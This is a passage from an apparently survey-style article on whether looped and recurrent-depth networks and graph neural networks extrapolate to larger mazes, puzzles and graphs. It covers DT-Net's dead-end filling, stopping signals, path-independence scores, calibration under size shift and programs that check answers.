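Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops, and the outputs were identical 98.8% of the time. On loop-free mazes, a match is weak evidence that DT-Net works like dead-end filling, since any correct solver would give the same answer. The mazes with loops are more informative because DT-Net usually gave the same wrong answer as dead-end filling on them. PI-Net's outputs looked similar but often had gaps, so exact matches were much rarer.

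Dead-end filling works on mazes whose start has several open neighbors, but DT-Net often fails on them. Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned an approximate version of dead-end filling, which works when the start is a dead end.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a very different solver with the same weakness. This small model also learned to fill dead ends, and it solved none of the test mazes in Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes with loops. Choosing between two sides of a loop requires knowing how far each is from the goal, and the model had nowhere to store distances. It solved 99.9% of the test mazes after it was given a layer that could hold something like a map of distances and was trained on mazes with loops.

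### Why larger test mazes didn't reveal the problem

In a loop-free maze of any size, marking the shortest path gives the same answer as filling the dead ends and marking whatever is left. DT-Net therefore couldn't learn the difference from its loop-free training mazes, and testing it on larger loop-free mazes couldn't show which rule it had learned. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this is a case of goal misgeneralization, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.

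The 2026 network from Etcheverry and colleagues may have the same limitation. They describe waves of activity that spread through the maze and then prune the dead-end paths, which sounds a lot like dead-end filling. They trained a separate network for mazes with several solutions, so their 201×201 result doesn't show whether the first network could handle loops.

Outside a benchmark, larger problems are often different in other ways too. A 9×9 maze has 25 cells, and a loop-free one has 16 walls between neighboring cells. A 99×99 maze has 2,500 cells and 2,401 such walls. Removing any of these walls creates a loop. Suppose that each is missing with a small probability, independently of the others:

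| Chance that a wall is missing | 9×9 mazes with a loop | 99×99 mazes with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 91% |
| 1% | 15% | over 99.9% |

In the first row, a tester who graded 100 small mazes would have an 85% chance of seeing no loops, but about a fifth of the large mazes would have at least one. Dead-end filling would get all of those wrong. To the tester, the solver would seem to fail because the mazes were large, when it actually failed because they had loops. Larger road maps also tend to have more loops, since a hamlet may have a single lane with a few turnings, while a city has thousands of blocks to drive around. A checked range should therefore cover properties such as loops as well as size.

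### Training on mazes with loops

An obvious fix is to include loops in the training data. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different numbers of loops, replacing PI-Net with a simpler design called IT-Net. DT-Net's overall accuracy on a mix of maze sizes and loop rates rose sharply when they removed each wall with a probability of 1%, which puts a loop in about 15% of the training mazes.

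However, the networks trained on more loops were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Only a DT-Net newly trained on mazes without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Knutson and colleagues couldn't identify an algorithm that the retrained networks followed, or a clear pattern in which mazes they solved. Accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

Other solvers do better on unfamiliar mazes. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) trained a network on Maze-Hard, then tested it on 30×30 mazes from another generator, with different corridor shapes and wall density. The network found a shortest path in 99.4% of them. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) reports that a video model fine-tuned only on easy mazes also improved on harder ones and on other types of maze, and concludes that the model learned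 a more general strategy. That may be true, but DT-Net's perfect results on large mazes would have supported the same conclusion.

### Which checks catch the errors?

One possible warning signal is whether the output is still changing. If it is, the network probably needs more iterations. Bansal and colleagues argued that their networks settle on a solution and so need no special rule for when to stop. But an output can also settle on a wrong answer. DT-Net's outputs on mazes with loops stopped changing after 30 iterations, and PI-Net's errors on large mazes seem to have been just as stable. A user who accepted any settled output would accept them all, so by this signal the failures are silent. (The internal state can keep cycling even when the output is steady and correct, as the next section explains.)

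A short program that checks the path would catch all of these errors. It needs only the maze and the answer, and it verifies that

- the marked squares include the start and the goal, and no walls;
- the start and the goal each have exactly one marked neighbor, and every other marked square has exactly two;
- a walk from the start along the marked squares reaches the goal and leaves no marked squares over.

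A correct answer always passes the check, because if a square on a shortest path had a third marked neighbor, stepping straight to that neighbor would give a shorter path. In a maze without loops, only the correct answer passes, because there is only one path. By this check, PI-Net's errors on large mazes and both networks' errors around the start square are therefore loud failures, as are the single wrong pixels in the 201×201 mazes if the check works pixel by pixel.

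The rule about neighbors matters once mazes have loops. In these mazes, DT-Net's typical output connects the start to the goal without crossing a wall, so a program that checked only those two things would accept it. The program that applies the neighbor rule rejects it because the path splits in two. It also rejects PI-Net's outputs when they have gaps.

But even the strict check doesn't prove that a path is the shortest. In the maze with a loop above, the 12-step detour on its own passes every test. Knutson and colleagues show a real example from IT-Net, which marked a valid path of length 11 where they give the shortest as 8. (One of these numbers must be slightly off, since the lengths of two routes between the same squares always differ by an even number.)

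Such errors can make up most of a network's failures. On Maze-Hard, Spitznagel and Keuper counted how many outputs connected the start to the goal without crossing walls, and how many of those were also as short as possible:

| Network | Valid path | Valid and shortest | Wrong answers that pass as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their main network | 98.6% | 94.2% | about 3 in 4 |
| Variant designed for Sudoku | 93.8% | 81.3% | about 2 in 3 |

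Their definition of a valid path doesn't mention branches, so the stricter program might catch some of these errors. It would accept the rest.

Comparing the output with a stored solution, when one exists, is also a poor test because a correct answer may look nothing like the stored one. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), a Maze-Hard maze can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ equally short paths. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a network to reproduce one particular shortest path per maze. It matched that path 88% of the time, but more than 98% of its outputs were valid.

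To show that a path is the shortest, a program has to rule out every shorter route, including those through squares the network didn't mark. Breadth-first search does this by exploring outward from the start one step at a time, so it first reaches the goal by a shortest path. In the maze with a loop, that path takes 8 steps, so the 12-step answer is too long. But a program that runs this search has solved the maze itself and doesn't need the network. The section on graphs describes certificates that let a program confirm a shortest path without searching for it again.

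## Can a recurrent-depth network tell that it has not solved the problem?

A short program can check most of a maze solver's answers, but many problems have no such check. Recurrent-depth networks build up an answer over many iterations, so someone with access to the internal state can watch whether that state is still changing. This offers another possible warning that the network has not solved the problem.

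Let uₜ be the state after t iterations, a long list of numbers, and let x be the input. The repeated block f combines the two to produce the next state:

uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, x)

Some final layers then turn the state into an answer. The residual is the distance between successive states:

rₜ = ‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖

When the residual is zero, the state is a fixed point, so further iterations change neither the state nor the answer. As a toy example, suppose the state is a single number and each iteration replaces u with (u + 1)/2. Starting from 9, the state goes to 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, with residuals of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, approaching the fixed point at 1.

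Programs often stop iterating once the residual falls below a small tolerance. But whether the state has settled is not a reliable sign of whether the problem is solved. For example, dead-end filling settles exactly when it has finished in a maze without loops, but it settles on a wrong answer in a maze with a loop.

### States that cycle and states that settle

A network can give the right answer even if its state never settles. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net and PI-Net, the two maze solvers from the previous section, on 100 loop-free mazes of each size. They let each network run for 3,000 iterations and then examined the next 400 states. PI-Net always reached a fixed point, but DT-Net rarely did:

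| DT-Net's state | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at a fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between two points | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Alternates between two loops | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other cycles | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the state alternates between two points, the residual levels off at the distance between them instead of falling to zero. DT-Net still had perfect accuracy on mazes where this happened. The final layers give the same output for many different states, so the state can keep changing without affecting the answer. A rule that flagged every unsettled state would flag all of DT-Net's answers on mazes of 19×19 and larger, even though they were right.

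PI-Net has the opposite problem. It reached a fixed point on every 69×69 maze, including the ones it got wrong.

A looser tolerance would fix only the false alarms. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PI-Net, also found cycles that gave right answers in a related maze network. The points in these cycles were separated by only about 0.5% to 1.5% of the state's overall size. A tolerance of 2% would accept such cycles, but also PI-Net's wrong answers.

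### The same result from every starting state

Anil and colleagues proposed testing instead whether the network ends up in the same place whatever state it starts from, a property they call path independence. Repeatedly replacing u with (u + 1)/2 is path independent, because u approaches 1 from any starting number. Repeatedly replacing u with u + 1 is not, because the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps. A network that always ends in the same cycle still counts as path independent.

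Their measure is the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two inputs, A and B, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Start from a state of all zeros and run the network on A for many iterations. Do the same for B, and record both final states.
2. Run the network on A again, but start from B's final state. Run it on B again, starting from A's final state.
3. For each input, compute the cosine similarity between its two final states, and average the results.

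The cosine similarity of two states a and b is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Most of the experiments used ten different starting states per input.

The score could serve as a warning signal because computing it doesn't require the correct answers. Anil and colleagues computed it for networks trained on 9×9 mazes or 32-bit prefix sums (the running parity after each bit) and tested on 13×13 mazes or 64-bit strings. They also searched for starting states that would make the networks fail.

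| Network | Alignment score | Accuracy from the usual start | Accuracy from the worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

Path independence seems to cause better extrapolation as well as indicate it. Retraining 12 prefix-sum networks with random starting states for half of the examples raised both alignment and accuracy. Penalizing networks for reaching similar final states from different starts lowered both.

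These results compare whole networks, but a user needs to know which of one network's answers are wrong. The first row of the table is discouraging. Its overall score is 0.32, so the right answers could average at most about 0.52, even if every wrong answer had the lowest possible score of −1. Low scores are therefore common among right answers too in a path-dependent network.

To test the score on individual answers, Anil and colleagues took the 12 networks trained with random starting states, which were the most accurate, and scored 300 strings at each of five lengths from 16 to 256 bits. Right answers tended to have high scores and wrong ones low scores, and the team suggests using the score to check predictions without labels. But they show this only in a histogram and report no AUROC or threshold. The histogram also pools all five lengths, so part of the difference in scores may reflect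 length.

The alignment score does have one advantage over the residual, which is that it separates the two kinds of run that did not settle. Some cycled around a point, and a few diverged, meaning that the state never approached a steady pattern. Both kinds had large residuals, but the cycling runs had high alignment scores and mostly right answers, while the diverging runs had low scores and mostly wrong ones.

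Errors that a network makes consistently would be a harder test of the alignment score. PI-Net is path independent, yet it fails on some mazes whose start has several open neighbors and on many mazes with loops. The main text of Knutson and colleagues' paper gives no alignment scores for these mazes, so it doesn't show whether the score would have flagged the errors.

A path-independence score may not reveal that a network has failed, because path independence means that the answer depends only on the input, not that it is right. A network that had learned dead-end filling could discard any starting state, fill the dead ends and leave the loop in place. It would then give the same wrong answer from every start, with a score near 1. Agreement between repeated samples from a language model has a similar weakness, since it misses mistakes that recur in every sample.

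### Networks that learn when to stop

Developers can also train a network to output its own stopping signal. *Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) studied a 7-million-parameter network that solves hard Sudoku puzzles. At each step, the network outputs a completed grid and an estimate of the probability that the grid is correct. It stops when this estimate exceeds 0.5, or after 16 steps.

Dillon ran 12 attempts at each puzzle in parallel (three trained networks, each with four rotations of the puzzle) and kept the answer from whichever attempt stopped first. This method got 97.2% of puzzles right, compared with 91.5% for averaging the 12 outputs. On 86.3% of puzzles, at least one attempt stopped at the first opportunity, and the method got 99.2% of these puzzles right. It got 78% right on puzzles that took eight or more steps.

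One can estimate from these figures how well speed would work as a warning. Suppose a user flags every puzzle on which no attempt stops at once. Out of 1,000 puzzles, the method gets 28 wrong, and about 7 of those errors are among the 863 instant answers. The rule would therefore flag about 21 of the 28 wrong answers, along with 116 of the 972 right ones. It would make three quarters of the failures loud, but it would also reject 12% of the right answers.

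When a single network failed, its estimate generally stayed below 0.5, and it stopped before the eighth step on fewer than 5% of the failures. Many of these errors depended on how the puzzle was written. Relabeling the digits (turning every 3 into a 7, for example) doesn't change a Sudoku's logic, but when Dillon tried eight relabelings, at least one led to a correct solution on 89% of the puzzles the network had failed. Comparing answers across relabelings might therefore expose many errors.

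The experiment doesn't show how the stopping signal behaves on problems beyond the training range, because all the puzzles had the same 9×9 grid and the same number of given digits, and the test puzzles resembled the training puzzles. The puzzles did vary in difficulty, and the network took longer on those that were harder for a conventional solver. But the stopping signal is itself a trained output, so on larger problems it has to extrapolate too.

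A rule that reads the network's behavior directly can sometimes beat a learned one. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a small looped language model and measured how much its prediction for the next token changed at each iteration. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between successive probability distributions, p and q:

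KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions being compared are identical. The average KL divergence fell from 0.39 at the second iteration to 0.0005 at the eighth and 0.000009 at the sixteenth. Half of the tokens had settled by about the sixth iteration, but 10% were still changing at the eighth. Stopping each token once its KL divergence fell below a threshold gave the same quality as running eight iterations for every token, but used an average of 4.94 iterations. A small classifier trained to predict when tokens would settle needed an average of 7.99.

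Stopping once the state settled saved computation here because further iterations didn't improve the predictions. The average loss stayed at 3.20 from 8 iterations to 32, which means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 4%. Much of this uncertainty is unavoidable, since text can continue in many ways, but the state settled even though the predictions weren't good.

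### Confidence on longer chains of facts

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested looped transformers on problems that grow in depth. The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two facts, or hops: the performer is John Lennon, and Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. The team built an artificial version with 200 entities and 10 relations. Each query named a starting entity and a chain of relations, and the model had to output the final entity without writing down the ones in between.

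A model trained with eight iterations on chains of up to 12 hops could answer queries of up to 19 hops if it ran for more iterations. With only eight, it did poorly on anything deeper than its training data. Accuracy fell again when it ran for too many iterations, which is the overthinking that Bansal and colleagues had described in maze solvers.

Kohli and colleagues measured confidence as the margin between the correct entity's score and the highest score of any other entity. The average margin rose with the number of iterations, peaked and then declined, and the peak was lower for longer chains. They conclude that the models are less confident on deeper problems, and so more easily disrupted by extra iterations.

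A user can't compute the margin without knowing the correct entity, so can't use it as a warning. The margin can also be low when the model is confident in a wrong answer. If the correct entity scores 2 and a wrong one scores 3, the margin is −1. If the wrong entity's score rises to 8, the margin falls to −6, and the model is almost certain of the wrong answer. The average margins therefore don't show whether wrong answers came with low confidence.

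Kohli and colleagues also designed a stopping rule that needs no correct answers. It combines the KL divergence with entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The model stops when the KL divergence between successive predictions is below 0.01 and the entropy is below 3. Stopping on KL divergence alone often ended the computation too early, because the prediction could barely change between iterations while the entropy was still high. Adding the entropy condition gave better results.

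An entropy of 3 still allows a lot of uncertainty. If the logarithm is natural, 3 is the entropy of an even split among about 20 options. The team used the rule to choose when to stop, not to detect errors. One could flag any query on which the rule never triggers, but this would miss every wrong answer the model settles on with confidence.

An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show much better extrapolation, with models trained on up to 40 hops doing well on chains of 80. The team then looked inside a model working on a 60-hop chain and found that its answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In that dataset, the end of a long chain often nearly determined the answer, so the model could ignore most of the hops. The team fixed this by making each relation a one-to-one mapping, so that a mistake at any hop would carry through to the end. As with DT-Net on loop-free mazes,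 success on larger problems had hidden the rule the model was using.

### Different runs, different results

Even if a warning signal works for one trained network, it may not work for another. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers on binary sums with fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. They repeated the training up to 32 times with different random seeds. Among runs that did similarly well on short sums, some kept working on longer ones and others failed almost at once. Fixing either the starting weights or the order of the training data didn't remove the variation.

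The team compared several ways of choosing the number of iterations during training. The table's first results column counts an answer as right if it was right at any tested number of iterations, which can only be checked with the answer key. The second column uses each method's own stopping rule. The last gives the standard deviation of the first column across runs.

| Task and number of iterations in training | Right at some point | Right when stopped | Spread between runs |
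|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| Addition, one per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Addition, one per digit, varied randomly by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Addition, learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |
| Copying, one per symbol | 68.7% | 43.8% | 13.2 points |
| Copying, learned | 43.2% | 41.3% | 2.7 points |

Models always trained with 20 iterations reached the right sum at some iteration about twice as often as they returned it as their final answer. Kuo and colleagues also measured how often the answer changed from one iteration to the next, which a user can do without knowing the right answer. Varying the number of iterations in training made the answers settle sooner and narrowed the gap between how often models reached the right sum and how often they returned it.

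Models that were more consistent between runs weren't always more accurate. On the copying task, the learned stopping rule gave consistent results between runs and lost few right answers by stopping at the wrong time, but 57% of the answers were wrong at every tested number of iterations.

Dillon's Sudoku solver estimates whether its answer is correct, so it can reach the step limit with a low estimate. The learned stopping rule in Kuo and colleagues' experiments instead assigns each iteration a probability of stopping. These probabilities must add up to one, so any probability left over goes to the last allowed iteration. The rule therefore always produces a stopping point, even if the problem is still unsolved.

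### Reaching an answer and holding it

Running a network for longer is safe only if it doesn't lose a right answer once it has one. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proposes three conditions:

- **The fixed point attracts nearby states.** Close to a fixed point, each iteration roughly multiplies any small deviation by a matrix. The deviation dies out if all of the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. A factor of 0.5 shrinks it about a thousandfold in ten iterations, while a factor of 1.1 makes it 2.6 times larger.
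- **The fixed point depends on the input.** If a network receives the input only at the start, then under mild assumptions its fixed points are isolated and don't vary with the input, so it can only choose among them. Feeding the input back in at every iteration removes this limit.
- **Many settings of the weights are stable.** If only a narrow range of weights gives stable fixed points, training can easily miss it.

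Labovich's experiments on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums broadly fit this account. After training on 32-bit prefix sums, networks that received the input only once solved none of the 512-bit ones. Rescaling the state after each iteration helped keep it stable, and the best networks with this step beat the best ones without it by 13 percentage points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

Labovich considers the conditions necessary but not sufficient. They describe what happens near a fixed point, so they don't guarantee that the network ever reaches it. The stability conditions also don't require the fixed point to be the right answer. Whether the conditions are necessary depends on the goal. Labovich counts only a correct fixed point as success, but DT-Net kept giving right answers while its state cycled.

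Ordinary training may not teach a network to keep an answer once it has found it. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers the rules of a small machine and 32 input symbols in sequence, and the network had to work out the machine's state and output after those symbols. When training rewarded only the final answer at iteration 32, accuracy was 100% at that iteration, 61% one iteration later and 22% at iteration 64.

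If a user tested these answers by running the network twice as long and flagging any that changed, the test would flag about 78% of the right ones. But networks trained to give the answer after one randomly chosen symbol in each example, still at iteration 32, kept 99.8% of their final answers until iteration 64, so the same test would flag almost none of them. The difference probably arises because the answer after the k-th symbol first appears around iteration k, so these networks have to hold early answers until iteration 32. All the answers were right at iteration 32, so the experiment doesn't show whether wrong ones would change.

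Holding an answer is also different from extrapolating to longer inputs. After 96 iterations on series of 64 symbols, twice the training length, the networks trained on random positions got 83% of final answers right. Networks trained only on final answers, but with a varying number of iterations, got 93%.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a part of the computation is finished once its answer appears. They took the networks that held their answers best and froze each symbol's internal state at the iteration when its answer normally became readable. Accuracy on the final answer fell from 100% to 4%. Freezing the states a few iterations later did not reduce accuracy, so the networks evidently need those iterations to make a state usable by the rest of the computation.

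The team found the same pattern in a published maze network that never lost a solution once it had found one. The network solved none of 32 mazes when they froze each pixel's state as soon as its answer appeared, but solved all 32 when they waited four more iterations before freezing it. Stopping each part of a problem as soon as its answer looks ready can therefore make the whole answer wrong.

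## What happens on larger graphs?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Mazes are graphs, and so are molecules, road maps and social networks. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node and updates these lists in rounds, a process called message passing. In each round, every node combines its own numbers with the sum or average of its neighbors' numbers, using the same weights for every node. (An earlier section explained how the choice of sum or average affects confidence.) After the last round, the network makes a prediction for each node, or pools the nodes' numbers to make one for the whole graph. The weights don't depend on the number of nodes, so the same network can run on a graph of any size.

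### Counting edges

Being able to run on a larger graph doesn't make the network right about it, even on a task as easy as counting edges. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, analyzed this task for a network with a single layer. Every node starts with the number 1, computes a + w × (its number of neighbors), and the network adds up the results. Each edge gives two nodes a neighbor, so for a graph with n nodes and m edges the output is

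output = a·n + 2w·m

The right weights are a = 0 and w = 0.5. But suppose the only training graph is a triangle, which has three nodes and three edges. The output is then 3a + 6w, which equals 3 whenever a + 2w = 1. One of the many solutions is a = 0.4 and w = 0.3:

| Graph | Edges | Output with a = 0, w = 0.5 | Output with a = 0.4, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four nodes, every pair joined | 6 | 6 | 5.2 |
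| Ten nodes, every pair joined | 45 | 45 | 31 |
| Ring of 1,000 nodes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Training moves the weights from a random start to the nearest solution, which is almost never the right one. A standard penalty on large weights doesn't help. Among the perfect fits to the triangle, it favors a = w = 1/3, which gives 5.33 for the four-node graph instead of 6. Adding the four-node graph to the training data does help, because it adds the equation 4a + 12w = 6, and only a = 0 and w = 0.5 satisfy both that and the triangle's equation.

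The last row of the table shows how tests on larger graphs can miss an error. A ring has as many edges as nodes, like the triangle, so the wrong weights give the right answer on a ring of any size. A tester who tried rings of up to 1,000 nodes would find no errors, even though the network fails on a graph of four nodes. DT-Net's perfect scores on large loop-free mazes hid its flaw in the same way.

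### Unfamiliar neighborhoods

For deeper networks, Yehudai and colleagues use the term "d-pattern" for the information a node can receive about its surroundings. If all nodes start out identical, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbors, or degree. Its 2-pattern adds the degrees of those neighbors, and so on. A network with d rounds of message passing gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern. With two extra layers, weights can be chosen to give each pattern in a finite list any desired output, independently of the others.

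Perfect performance on small graphs may not predict performance on large ones. If every large graph contains at least one pattern that never occurs in the small graphs, a network can solve the task perfectly on the small graphs and still be wrong by any chosen amount on all the large ones.

This proves only that bad solutions exist, so the team also tested whether training finds them. They labeled random graphs with the output of a fixed "teacher" network, then trained a second network to match it, so a perfect solution existed for every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes had a 30% chance of an edge. On larger graphs with the same 30% chance, where each node has more neighbors, the error grew with size. When the team lowered the chance of an edge to keep the average number of neighbors constant, the network did much better on large graphs. Its error on graphs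 of 100 nodes was lowest when the chance was 15%, which gives each node about as many neighbors on average as in training.

Later work fits this account. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained models of spreading processes and other dynamics on 64-node graphs and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes. Extrapolation was hard where degrees varied widely, as in networks with a few highly connected hubs. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), models trained to find communities, a task that depends mostly on a node's surroundings, lost only about 2% on larger graphs. Counting all the triangles in a graph was harder to extrapolate. Of three designs that learned to do it on small graphs, GIN failed on larger ones and the other two kept working.

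On real data, the link between differences in local patterns and loss of accuracy is weaker. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on the smaller half of the graphs in seven datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0% on held-out small graphs and 63.5% on the large ones. Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on five datasets but rose on the other two, which were protein datasets. The researchers also measured how much the local patterns of small and large graphs differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). NCI1, a set of molecules, and D&D, a set of proteins, had similar scores (0.16 and 0.15), but accuracy fell by about 10 points on NCI1 and rose by 5 on D&D.

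### Imitating an algorithm

A network that has learned an actual algorithm should be able to handle unfamiliar patterns. Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning try to build such networks by training them to imitate an algorithm's steps on small inputs. The field's standard benchmark, CLRS, has 30 tasks from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Models are usually trained on inputs of up to 16 nodes and tested on inputs of 64. The training data include both the answers and "hints", which record the algorithm's state after each step.

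Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, used the fact that an algorithm's next step often depends on only a small part of its input. Bubble sort, for example, starts by comparing 2 and 1 whether the list is [2, 1, 3] or [2, 1, 5, 3]. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, adds elements that don't affect the next step and trains the network to represent that step the same way with and without them. These are some of the scores on larger inputs, for Hint-ReLIC and the best earlier model:

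| Algorithm | Earlier model | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest paths from one node) | 96.7% | 95.5% |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 46.5% | 72.2% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 76.8% |
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 95.2% |

These scores give partial credit for each correct part of an answer. If a network gets each of 64 nodes right 95.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole graph right only about 5% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the true figure should be higher. Still, *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) confirms that existing methods had high node accuracy but poor whole-graph accuracy on Bellman–Ford and on Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to connect all the nodes.

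Some newer networks extrapolate perfectly to larger graphs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's DNAR solves several CLRS problems with 100% correctness. According to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), it gives each node a discrete state and handles continuous quantities, such as path lengths, separately. This probably helps because small errors can't build up in a discrete state. But DNAR trains on the correct state at every step, so its developers need an algorithm for it to imitate. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* found that this approach doesn't work well for hard optimization problems, where practical algorithms only approximate the best answer.

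Other results from the past year are mixed. *GraphBench* (2025) tested networks on seven graph algorithms and found strong results overall but imperfect extrapolation to larger graphs. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) still calls unseen sizes "a critical challenge", while *FloydNet* (2026) extends the test from 64 nodes to 256. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) trained networks on two or three steps of Bellman–Ford, using training graphs chosen on theoretical grounds, and tested them on up to 1,024 nodes. (A later section covers guarantees of this kind, including for looped transformers that decide whether two nodes are connected.)

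Matching the algorithm's steps on small graphs isn't enough either. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a network that reproduced every training hint for a graph search. On graphs outside its training range, it marked nodes as reached before the search had reached them. The paper identifies this as the type of bad solution that Yehudai and colleagues described. Anyone checking the network's intermediate marks could catch the error without knowing the answer, because a search can only reach a node from a neighbor it has already reached. The error might not show in the final output, though, since the search eventually reaches every node in a connected graph.

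### Confidence on the largest graphs

In *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2023) measured calibration on graphs larger than those in training. They used four of the seven datasets from Yehudai and colleagues with the same split, training on the smaller half of the graphs and testing on the largest tenth. Each task has two classes.

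They also proposed a method for improving calibration, called G-ΔUQ. It gives the network each input in two parts, a random reference point c (the "anchor") and the difference x − c. During training the anchor keeps changing, so the network learns to give the same answer from many starting points. At test time, it answers with ten anchors. If μ is the average prediction and σ the spread, the adjusted prediction is

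μ × (1 − σ)

Confidence therefore falls when the anchors lead to different answers. For larger graphs, Trivedi and colleagues recommend the version in which x is the network's summary of the whole graph, taken just before the final classifier. The table averages their results over three types of network.

| Dataset | Average nodes (training, test) | Share of class A (training, test) | Accuracy (without, with G-ΔUQ) | Calibration error (without, with G-ΔUQ) |
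|---|---|---|---|---|
| D&D | 144, 746 | 35%, 80% | 67%, 75% | 0.21, 0.12 |
| NCI1 | 20, 61 | 62%, 19% | 60%, 63% | 0.26, 0.21 |
| NCI109 | 20, 61 | 62%, 21% | 62%, 60% | 0.30, 0.27 |
| Proteins | 15, 138 | 42%, 90% | 72%, 72% | 0.19, 0.15 |

Without the method, confidence was off by 19 to 30 percentage points on average. On the two NCI datasets, at least part of this error must be overconfidence. With two classes, confidence is never below 50%, so a network that is right about 60% of the time can't be underconfident by more than about 10 points overall.

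G-ΔUQ lowered the calibration error in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and network, but gaps of 12 to 27 points remained. The results also depend on where in the network the anchors go. With anchors at the first layer, one network classified only 9% of the large D&D graphs correctly, with a calibration error of 0.59, so its average confidence must have been nearly 70%. A developer without labeled large graphs couldn't have detected this failure.

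The third column of the table shows that class frequencies change along with size. In every dataset, the more common class among the small graphs is rare among the large ones. Always predicting the other class would be correct for 79% to 90% of the largest graphs, which is better than any of the averages in the table. Some of the lost accuracy and calibration may therefore come from the change in class frequencies, both here and in the tests by Yehudai and colleagues.

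In a later version of the same paper, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) also report AUROC, but there it measures how well softmax confidence separates unfamiliar graphs from familiar ones, not right answers from wrong ones. On two tests with artificial graphs of shifted sizes, ordinary networks scored 0.68 and 0.76. G-ΔUQ scored 0.68 and 0.69 when they trained the whole network with anchors, and 0.69 and 0.83 when they added it to an already trained network.

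### When a shift breaks calibration

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives a formula for how far confidence drifts from accuracy. It applies to a simple network that classifies nodes by averaging their neighbors' features. The main quantity is homophily, h, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. If the network is well calibrated on its training graph and gives a node a score of t, then

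confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−κt))

where κ depends on the homophily of both graphs and the noise in the features. The network is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. For example, if homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the class signal is as strong as the noise, κ is 0.28. A score of 2 then means 88% confidence but only 64% accuracy.

Bahi varied homophily, feature noise and edge placement, but not graph size. The formula also assumes that nodes have the same average number of neighbors in both graphs. If nodes in a larger graph had twice as many neighbors and nothing else changed, the same derivation would give κ = 2, because averaging over more neighbors cancels more noise. The network would then be underconfident on the larger graph. Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident could therefore depend on how the graph changes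 as it grows, although nobody seems to have tested this.

In this model, dividing every score by 1/κ restores calibration, but finding κ requires knowing the network's accuracy on the new graph. When Bahi used the correct labels to find the best divisor, calibration error fell to between 0.007 and 0.024 on five real graphs with added noise. A version that estimated accuracy without labels made calibration worse on all five. On one graph, it estimated accuracy at 81% when the true figure was 38%, and calibration error rose from 0.085 to 0.432. Someone with a network's predictions on unusually large graphs but no labels would have the same problem.

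### Errors that a program can catch

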